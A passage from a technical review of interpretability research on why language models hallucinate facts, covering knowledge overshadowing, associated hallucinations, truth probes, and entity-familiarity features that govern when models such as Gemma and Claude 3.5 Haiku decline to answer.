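Studies from 2025 found attention patterns that change along with errors. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis of knowledge circuits to "overshadowing", in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. They trained Pythia models on groups of random token sequences. In each group, 5, 25 or 100 sequences led to the same answer, and one sequence that differed from them by a single token led to a different answer. Early in training, the models gave the common answer to the rare sequence nearly 100% of the time, but they later learned the correct answer.

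As the errors declined, heads that gave more than 20% of their attention to the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit. When errors increased, some of these heads dropped out of it. In one circuit, a head in layer 5 fed the MLP of the same layer, and there the right answer overtook the wrong one. This pattern fits the claim about missing heads better than the Malaysia example does. But the heads and the right answers emerged together during training, so the comparison doesn't show which produced the other.

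Something similar happens when further training on new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) measured attention to a person's name as the model began its answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. Training on new facts altered this attention, and mixing a few known facts into the last stage of training restored it and reduced hallucination. Because such training changes weights throughout the model, the restored attention may not be what reduced hallucination.

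A model can use the same components to produce right and wrong answers. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied an error that depended on the prompt's format, and found that the circuits for right and wrong answers shared all of their main edges. The difference appeared only at a finer scale. In layer 25, one neuron was five times as active for the right answer, and another was four times as active for the wrong one. Although the study did not test fact recall, it shows that comparing circuit diagrams can miss what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

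Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe errors as a drift across layers, with no single faulty part. Their method applies the logit lens at the answer position in every layer and keeps the top-ranked words as the nodes of a small graph. To draw an edge from word $v$ to word $w$, they find the prompt token that most supports $v$, replace it with an unrelated token, and record how far the probability of $w$ falls:

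$$\Omega(v \Rightarrow w) = P(w \mid x) - P(w \mid \tilde{x}_v),$$

where $x$ is the original prompt and $\tilde{x}_v$ the altered one. A separate score tracks how well each layer's words fit the context. In a prompt about a river bank, the words in Qwen3-0.6B first related to rivers and then to finance, and the model gave the financial answer. The researchers mark the layer where the drift begins, the layer where the wrong sense overtakes the right one, and the layer where the model is committed to it.

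As in the Malaysia example, the right interpretation is present early but later gives way to a wrong one. But the prompts test ambiguous words, whose meaning comes from context, rather than stored facts. The intervention changes the prompt and measures the final output, so the edges show which words in the prompt matter but not which component turned the model towards finance. Bhatia and colleagues say that the method is "not a mechanistic decomposition". In four models of roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer, its explanations scored 0.71 for faithfulness, against 0.59 for causal tracing. A language model gave these scores from the prompt, the answer and the explanation, without seeing the activations the explanation was supposed to describe.

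### Repairing the failed step

To show that L15H10 caused the Malaysia error, researchers would have to show that correcting only this head's output makes the model answer "Ringgit". They could take the corrected output from a rewording of the question that the model answers correctly. A prompt about Thailand would not work, because the head would then bring in information about Thailand. They would also need to patch other heads for comparison, since inserting any output that already contains "Ringgit" might make the word more probable. Yao and colleagues did not run this experiment. Their ROME edit made a mover head carry "Intel" by writing a new answer into the model, so it did not test whether failed recall could be repaired.

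In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts and found 27 prompts that produced both right and wrong answers. For a sample of these 27, he took a wrong run and replaced the residual stream at one layer, just after the first generated token, with its value from a right run of the same prompt. At the best layer, this corrected 33.3% of wrong runs, compared with 10.4% when he sampled again without patching. The reverse patch made up to 87.5% of right runs wrong, and he concludes that hallucination is easy to cause but hard to correct.

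That asymmetry is less striking than it looks. If fresh samples were right only 10.4% of the time, a disturbed run would often end in a wrong answer anyway, and the study has no matching control for spoiled runs. Each figure also comes from 24 trials. The paper reports three different correction rates for the same patch at layer 20 after the first token: 33.3%, 29.2% and 12.5%. Most of the 27 prompts contained a false premise or an invented entity, and only four were plain factual questions.

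His setup exposes a problem for the breakdown account. When the same prompt gives a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another, the activations are identical until the model samples its first token. No attention head can have behaved differently before that point, so the two runs first diverge through the random choice of a token. A circuit could still explain why the wrong token was so probable.

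*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched the residual stream from correct runs into incorrect ones, one layer at a time, and found that no layer or band of layers stood out as the place where the right token could be recovered. This result excludes StableLM-2, where the patch did not work properly. It is evidence against a fault confined to one layer, at least for these prompts, but the paper did not test individual heads.

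Huang and colleagues recovered a right answer by removing parts of the model. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M on invented facts, chose a prompt on which it still gave the common, wrong answer, and searched for the number of edges at which the pruned circuit most strongly favoured the rare, correct one. The resulting circuit gave the correct answer, which is good evidence that the model had stored the fact and that other components were masking it. But they selected the circuit for producing that answer, and they show one example without a success rate, so the result does not establish that a faulty head caused the error.

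Yu and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective to correct hallucinations. It rewards MLP outputs that favour the right answer and attention outputs that favour it over the model's earlier wrong one. They tested Llama-2 on reworded versions of questions it had got wrong, drawn from a set of Google searches. Their method raised accuracy to 47.6% and preserved 95.5% of the model's previously correct answers, compared with 41.8% and 82.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Pythia and GPT-J improved in the same way. Training the targeted layers evidently helps. However, the training supplied the right answers to the same questions, so the model could have learned facts it had never stored. The gain therefore does not show that the original errors were failures of recall.

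## Hallucination that follows the same path as a true answer

A model can give a false answer without any component failing. If it has learned a strong association between a subject and the wrong attribute, ordinary recall will retrieve that attribute just as it would a true one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that an important class of errors arises this way. If they are right, a detector that looks for signs of failed recall will miss these errors.

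### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. They suggest that a model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly with "Chicago", and can use it again to give "Chicago" as his birthplace, when the answer is Honolulu. (Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so even the supposedly correct answer is an error of this kind.)

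The additive account of recall by Chughtai and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose that heads that attend to "Obama" add 5 to the logit of "Chicago" and 3 to that of "Honolulu", while heads that attend to the relation add 3 to every city. "Chicago" then totals 8 and "Honolulu" 6, so "Chicago" is about seven times as likely, even though every head works as usual.

Cheang and colleagues call such an error an associated hallucination. They call it an unassociated hallucination when a model that has no information about a certain Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland, a plausible guess that hardly depends on her name.

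Their experiments did not use questions about cities. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people listed in Wikidata, with 12,293 prompts in all. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and compared the model's next-token probabilities without the block ($P$) and with it ($Q$). Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

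$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_t P_t\log\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac12\sum_t Q_t\log\frac{Q_t}{M_t}, \qquad M_t = \tfrac12(P_t+Q_t),$$

where $t$ runs over all tokens. It is zero if the block changes nothing and log 2, about 0.69, if the two distributions have no tokens in common. An error counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers. If that average were 0.30, an error at 0.35 would be associated and one at 0.25 unassociated.

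LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up about 16% of its errors, and the share for Mistral was similar.

### A shared path

The researchers then disrupted each stage of recall in turn. They corrupted the vectors at the subject, blocked attention from the last position to the subject over five layers at a time, and corrupted the vectors at the last position. Correct answers and associated hallucinations depended on the same stages at similar layers, while the disruptions affected unassociated hallucinations much less.

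The activations for associated hallucinations also resembled those for correct answers. In the middle layers, the subject's vector was about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated ones. At the last position, vectors from different prompts started with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in every group. By layer 25, this had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, because information about each subject had made the vectors more distinct. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations.

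Popularity helps explain the difference. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, LLaMA answered 5% of prompts correctly and produced associated hallucinations on 1% and unassociated ones on 94%. Among the most viewed subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated. A model has learned more about well-known people, including more associations that can lead to wrong answers. Cheang and colleagues infer that associated hallucinations may be a substantial part of what users encounter. But even for the most popular subjects, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common as associated ones.

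### Detection and refusal

To see whether the two kinds of error are equally easy to detect, the team trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal, in LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
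|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In Mistral, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and from 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree did no better at catching associated errors, scoring about 0.62 in both models.

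Refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline when it would otherwise give a false answer, had the same difficulty. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new prompts of that kind. It declined prompts that had led to associated errors and prompts it had answered correctly at nearly the same rate, 28% and 29.5%. Training on associated errors instead raised refusals on new ones to only 33%.

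### How much follows from the labels?

Some of these results follow from how the errors were labeled. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that associated errors must show a strong effect of attention, since they used attention to define them. The interventions on the subject and the last token, which they present as independent checks, are not fully independent of the labels. Corrupting the subject's vectors removes much of the same information as blocking attention to them, and vectors at the last position will tend to diverge between prompts whose outputs depend on the subject.

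The labels probably also sort errors by confidence. Removing the subject causes little divergence if the model spreads its probability over hundreds of first names either way, but usually much more if the model puts most of its probability on one name. Answer probability may therefore detect associated errors poorly partly because of how the team selected them. Even the modest score of 0.69 is hard to interpret, because every associated error lies above the divergence threshold while many correct answers lie below it. A probe could separate some of those correct answers from the errors by how strongly they depend on the subject. Comparing errors with correct answers of equal divergence would help to isolate any signal of truth.

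The popularity result supports the distinction better, because page views play no part in the labelling. Only 1% of answers about obscure people were associated errors, which also counts against the explanation that the model guesses a father's name from the apparent nationality of a surname. Such guesses would depend on the subject even if the model had learned nothing about that person, so they should be common for obscure people too.

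In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoid the circularity by setting the strength of the association in the training data. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. As $\rho$ rose towards 0.9, linear probes and confidence measures became much worse at detecting hallucinations. Refusal tuning, tested in models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, also worked less well.

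These errors concern people the model never saw in training, so they come from a general rule about surnames, not from a learned link like the one between Obama and Chicago. If the rule holds equally well for unseen people, a guess at $\rho=0.9$ would be right about nine times in ten. The detectors' problem may then be more a failure to detect guesses than a failure to detect falsehoods.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on real questions. They measured how often the entities in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the fifth with the most overlap. This is good evidence that strong associations make errors harder to detect, but it does not show that these errors follow the same internal path as true answers.

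### Do activations encode truth?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. But Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found signs of whether an answer is true in the same kind of activations. They trained probes on activations at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, their probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

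Some of their findings agree with those of Cheang and colleagues. When they sampled 30 answers per question, a probe scored 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A probe trained on one dataset also rarely did better than output probabilities on another, which is evidence against a single, general representation of truth.

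Probes can also score highly because the test is easy. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored at least 0.998 on a benchmark that pairs true completions with false ones, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" for the capital of France. The benchmark supplies the false answers, so they may not be the mistakes that the model's own associations would lead it to make.

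Comparing several answers to the same question is a stricter test. All the answers share the same subject, so a probe that detects only whether the model has information about the subject cannot rank them. Orgad and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers, and accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model did not favor the right answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this comparison into a definition of knowledge. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$. Given a scoring method $S$, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs that $S$ ranks correctly:

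$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations ranks correct answers above wrong ones more often, on average, than any score based on its output probabilities. Researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all three, a linear probe on the activations did better than the best output-based score, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

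One of their cases looks like an associated hallucination. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Output probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs ($K_q = 0.375$), while the probe did so in all eight. But the probe could have ranked "Volvo" higher only because the word appears in the question.

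Hidden knowledge helped only a little in correcting answers. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, although the samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of questions. The probe also may not measure truth independently of the answer the model chooses. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a probe's reading changed with the answer the model kept.

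The two sets of findings are compatible if activations carry different information at different points. At the end of the question, they mostly reflect how much the model draws on what it has learned about the subject. After the model processes a candidate answer, they can also carry some information about whether that answer is right. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether a probe can rank the right answer above an associated error for a given question.

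They also didn't sort associated errors by whether the model had the right fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found many confident errors in Llama and Gemma models that did have it, and *HACK* (2025) found that these form a consistent subset of errors, which makes random noise an unlikely cause.

### When a common fact masks a rare one

A frequent fact can displace a rarer one even if every sentence in the training data is true. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which a model names Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

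Overshadowing and associated hallucination overlap only partly. If the model neglects the relation, as with "singer", the error may depend heavily on the subject and count as associated. If it neglects a rare name and gives the usual answer for that type of sentence, the error hardly depends on the subject and would count as unassociated.

The relative overshadowing rate measures how far a model extends the common answer to the rare case:

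$$\mathrm{RO} = \frac{p(\text{common answer}\mid\text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer}\mid\text{common prompt})}.$$

Suppose a model gives the common answer to 180 of 200 common prompts, where that answer is right, and to 18 of 50 rare prompts, where it is wrong. The rates are 0.90 and 0.36, so the relative rate is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. Early in training, both rates might be only 0.05, making the relative rate 1. A high relative rate therefore means that the model fails to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, even if it seldom gives the common answer to either.

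Huang and colleagues tracked this rate with their PhantomCircuit framework in Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. After each pass through the training data, they tested 500 common and 500 rare prompts. Overshadowing rose early in training and later disappeared. Because the sequences were random, the models could recover only by memorising the rare answers.

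The researchers attribute this rise and fall to changes in how much common and rare prompts contribute to the training loss. Common prompts account for most of the loss at first, so training reduces the errors on those, and the model applies their answer too widely. As the model improves on common prompts, rare ones make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the errors on them. The rare prompts' share of the loss rose as recovery began in models of every size, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by altering that share directly.

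Larger models began overshadowing sooner and recovered faster. Larger datasets also brought it on sooner, but slowed recovery because there were more rare cases to memorise. A higher ratio of common to rare sequences also shortened overshadowing, partly because the dataset then contained fewer rare facts. With the dataset fixed at 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per sequence, it contained about 72,000 rare facts at a ratio of 5 to 1, but only about 4,300 at 100 to 1.

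These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who trained models until they converged and found more overshadowing in larger ones. The relative rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size and of the ratio of common to rare examples. If overshadowing always disappeared with enough training, this trend should not remain at convergence. Huang and colleagues suggest that large models trained on ordinary text never fully recover because the text contains too many different rare facts, but they did not run experiments at that scale.

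Even when a model gives the common answer, the rare condition can still affect its output. Zhang and colleagues mask words in the prompt to find which ones the model underweights, then adjust the next-token probabilities to reduce the influence of the dominant association. This method requires no further training and improved results by 27.9% on their own overshadowing test and by 13.1% and 18.3% on two other tests.

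The pruning repair by Huang and colleagues also begins by detecting the neglected words automatically. It then compares the prompt with a copy in which "something" replaces those words, to find the edges that help the model use them. Their appendix lists four prompts on which pruning changed the top prediction of Pythia-410M. In one, the labels imply that pruning changed the rare answer to the common one, which may be a labelling mistake. The team leaves a systematic evaluation to future work, so it is unclear whether pruning would also spoil answers that were already right.

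### Which kind of error is the Malaysia case?

Yao and colleagues attributed GPT-2's wrong answer, "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit", to mover head L15H10. But "Malaysian" is also strongly associated with Malaysia, so the head may have worked just as it does when the model answers correctly.

Cheang and colleagues' labelling method could not settle this. Blocking attention to "Malaysia" would probably shift the output a lot in either case, because a head that selects the wrong attribute still depends on the subject. A small shift would suggest that no effective mover head was carrying information about Malaysia.

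A better test would examine the same head on currencies that the model gets right. If L15H10 also promotes "Japanese" when the model correctly answers "yen", it is behaving normally on the Malaysia prompt, and the balance between competing answers explains the error. If it promotes "yen" on the Japan prompt but "Malaysian" on the Malaysia prompt, a selection error becomes more plausible. Patching in the head's output from a reworded Malaysia prompt that the model answers correctly could then show whether the head caused the error.

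*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) shows that such transfers between wordings can work. In each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts where the model answered a question correctly in one format but not in another. When they copied the residual stream at the start of the last quarter of layers from the successful prompt to the failing one, the model recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying from a different question recovered it in at most 12% of cases.

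Copying only the late MLP outputs worked in 50% to 90% of cases. Copying only the late attention outputs worked in 24% to 64%, and the advantage over copying from a different question was statistically significant in only two models. These results give little reason to expect a single attention head to be the usual cause, but they don't rule out L15H10, because it is in the 16th of 24 layers, just before the last quarter.

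Other experiments by Ruscio and Thompson help show whether the wrong answer has too much support or the right one too little. Across all the failures, they edited the final vector to give the right token the support typical of the model's successes. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of cases. Reducing the wrong token's support to the level typical of competitors in successful answers put the right token first in less than 8%. Weak support for the right answer therefore seems to be the more common problem, though many of the questions concern obscure subjects, and the model may have lacked the facts to answer them. For Malaysia, the same two edits would show whether correcting the answer takes more support for "Ringgit" or less for "Malaysian".

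## How a model recognises what it knows, and when it declines to answer

A model cannot recall a fact it never learned, so the best it can do is say that it doesn't know. Developers train chat models to do this, with mixed success. Some researchers therefore explain hallucination as a failure to decline. Unlike the recall accounts, which explain why a model gives a wrong answer instead of the right one, this account has to explain why the model answers at all.

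### Features for known and unknown entities

To decline at the right times, a model needs some internal sign of whether it knows anything about the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this sign in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the base models for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

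They then applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream at the last token of each name. For every feature $j$ they computed a separation score,

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. Because a feature might work only for films or only for players, the team ranked features by their lowest score across the four types.

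The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. In the smaller model, the known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the known-entity and unknown-entity features only track how predictable the tokens of a name are. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the features' activations and the probability of each token. They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown-entity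 feature was therefore active on more titles than the known-entity feature in all three models, but it missed many unfamiliar songs, perhaps partly because new songs often reuse old titles.

### Steering a model to decline or to invent

The autoencoders came from the base model, which Google had not yet trained to decline. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same features affect the chat model by steering it, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream:

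$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

The researchers added each direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message, for 100 questions about unknown entities. In the 2-billion-parameter model, adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for every type of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

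They also removed the unknown-entity direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could use it:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^\top d.$$

Refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than steering alone because it shows that the intact model relies on the direction when it declines. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

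The steering doses were large, about twice the length of the vector they were added to, and the model's answers changed with the dose. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified 2-billion-parameter model answered Berlin, although it had no information about him. At a dose of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400, it said it could find nothing about him. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player.

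The features also affect recall. In the smaller Gemma model, heads L18H5 and L20H3 carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt, as the extracting heads do in other models. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "Clippers". Both heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. When the team added the unknown-entity direction at the name, attention to the name fell even for known entities. Adding the known-entity direction raised that attention.

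To check that this was not a general effect of steering, they compared each direction with ten random features. The known-entity direction raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven in Llama. The unknown-entity direction lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in the smaller Gemma, all ten in Llama, but only one in the larger Gemma. (The second-best unknown-entity feature in that model beat nine.)

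This suggests another explanation for why, as Yao and colleagues claim, some hallucinating circuits lack an effective mover head. The head may be working normally but contributing little because the model does not recognise the subject. Weak attention to a name does not by itself make a model decline to answer, however. A base model would still guess, so another mechanism must make a model say "I don't know" when the subject is unfamiliar.

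### The default-refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed a circuit for this step in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The graph for the start of that apology suggests the following steps:

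1. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features. These features are also active when the assistant disputes the premise of a question or reports that it lacks information.
2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which add to the activation of the "can't answer" group.
3. Features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but the "can't answer" features have more influence on the output, and the model apologises.

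Declining is therefore the default in this circuit, and the model answers only when something suppresses that default. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. That group is then inactive or only weakly active, and the model answers "Basketball".

Interventions on the original model mostly matched the graphs. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it give a one-word reply such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

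The circuit may also explain an error that the model made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

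They conclude that the model recognised Karpathy's name and so tried to answer, even though it didn't know the answer. His association with deep learning then made a well-known deep learning paper a plausible guess. This fits well with the work on associated hallucinations, because association would explain which wrong answer the model gave once recognition had led it to answer.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

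The argument from this circuit to a cause of hallucination runs as follows:

- By default, an assistant model is set to decline.
- Recognising the subject of a question suppresses this default.
- A model can recognise a subject without having stored the fact that the user wants.
- So the model will answer some questions that it cannot answer correctly, and it will give whatever its associations support best.

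A toy calculation shows how partial familiarity could be enough. All of its numbers are invented. Let $r$ be how strongly the model recognises a name, from 0 to 1. The default and the unknown-name features together give the "can't answer" features an activation of 6, and recognition subtracts $8r$, down to a minimum of zero:

$$c = \max(0,\; 6 - 8r).$$

Let $c$ be the logit for declining, and let the logit for giving some answer be fixed at 3. The probability of declining is then $1/(1+e^{-(c-3)})$.

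| Name | Recognition $r$ | "Can't answer" activation $c$ | Probability of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 6 | 95% |
| Andrej Karpathy | 0.5 | 2 | 27% |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 5% |

The model switches from declining to answering at $r = 0.375$, long before it recognises the name as well as it recognises Jordan's. Because $r$ depends only on the name, the model would be as likely to answer a question about Jordan's great-grandmother as one about his sport.

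A model can know a name without knowing a given fact, but the argument also requires that the features which suppress declining respond to the name and not to whether the fact is available. These features were active on the Karpathy prompt, where the model gave a wrong answer, even though their label, "known answer", suggests that they respond to whether the fact is available.

This evidence would be stronger if Lindsey and colleagues had shown that the model knew none of Karpathy's papers. He is a co-author of "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", so the model may have stored a correct answer and confused two similar titles. In that case, its decision to answer was reasonable and the error was in recall. Asking the model for the same information in several ways would help to tell the two explanations apart.

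The Gemma features can't answer this, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded the partly known entities, which are the cases in question. They did look for a signal specific to the question, though. In the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they found a feature that was more active just before wrong answers than right ones. It is also active on news text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause investigators have not found. The feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model seems to have some information about whether it can answer, but often answers wrongly anyway.

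If familiarity makes a model much more likely to answer, that would also explain why refusal tuning helped so little with the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied.

Lindsey and colleagues found that activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline to name Jordan's sport. Most of their interventions had an interesting effect only at strengths far above the features' natural activations. The team infers from these results that it has found only part of the mechanism. Its graphs gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

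The known-entity features were still active in the Jordan experiment and could have kept the "can't answer" group suppressed, which may explain the result. A more serious problem is that the interventions were unnaturally strong, so their effects are weak evidence that natural changes in recognition decide whether the model declines.

### Familiarity comes in degrees

If partial recognition can change whether a model answers, models should represent familiarity in degrees. Brzezinka (2026) tested this in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, using 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. He asked twelve chat models who or what each one was, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of the question, before the models began to answer.

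The probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each of the four families he tested. A classifier given only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so the spelling of the invented names could explain much of the probe's performance, but not all of it.

Only some models also distinguished degrees of familiarity among real entities. In seven models with extensive training on Polish text, from the Bielik and PLLuM families, the correlation between the probe's score and page views ranged from 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3 it was at most 0.11, and larger models did no better. PLLuM's developers made two of their models by training existing ones further on Polish, and the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. All the probes were trained on the most viewed entities, which favours a link with popularity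 but cannot explain the differences between models.

Results from Bielik support the distinction between recognising a subject and knowing about it. For the 11-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least viewed entities to 68% for the most viewed. The model's probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.93, but separated right from wrong answers about real entities with an AUROC of only 0.76. The model therefore gives some wrong answers about people and places it appears to recognise.

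To test whether the signal depends on the language of the question, Brzezinka replaced the Polish wording with English in six Bielik and Gemma 4 models. A probe trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of its performance in the other, but this overstates how general the signal is, because the probe was tested on the same names it had seen in training. On names they had not seen, the probes kept 98% to 100% of their performance in Bielik but only 74% to 93% in Gemma 4.

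He also steered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, using the difference between its average activations for 42 well-known athletes and for 84 obscure or invented ones. Steering away from familiarity raised the refusal rate for the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards it lowered the rate for the others from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal and mostly turned the output into nonsense.

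These changes were much smaller than those in the Gemma 2 experiments. The change that made the model decline every question was about 39% of the average length of the residual stream vector, and the one that removed all refusals was about 13%. But Brzezinka applied them at every token position, including while the model wrote its answer, and tested them on the same athletes he had used to build the direction. He notes that the experiment shows this direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to answer.

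A second direction, in a later layer, separated the questions about unfamiliar athletes that the model declined from those it answered. Pushing activations against this direction cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing towards it had no effect on questions about well-known athletes. This is consistent with a middle layer that detects familiarity and a later stage that prepares the refusal.

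### Detecting a fake entity without declining

A model's activations can distinguish fake entities from real ones even when the model goes on to invent answers about the fake ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated 50 questions about fake entities from 50 about real ones without error. Yet on a set of 100 questions with false premises, the model invented an answer about 70% of the time.

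The team tried several ways to turn detection into refusal. They found an autoencoder feature in layer 22 that was active on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change refusals. This seems to contradict the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues obtained with a similar feature in the same model.

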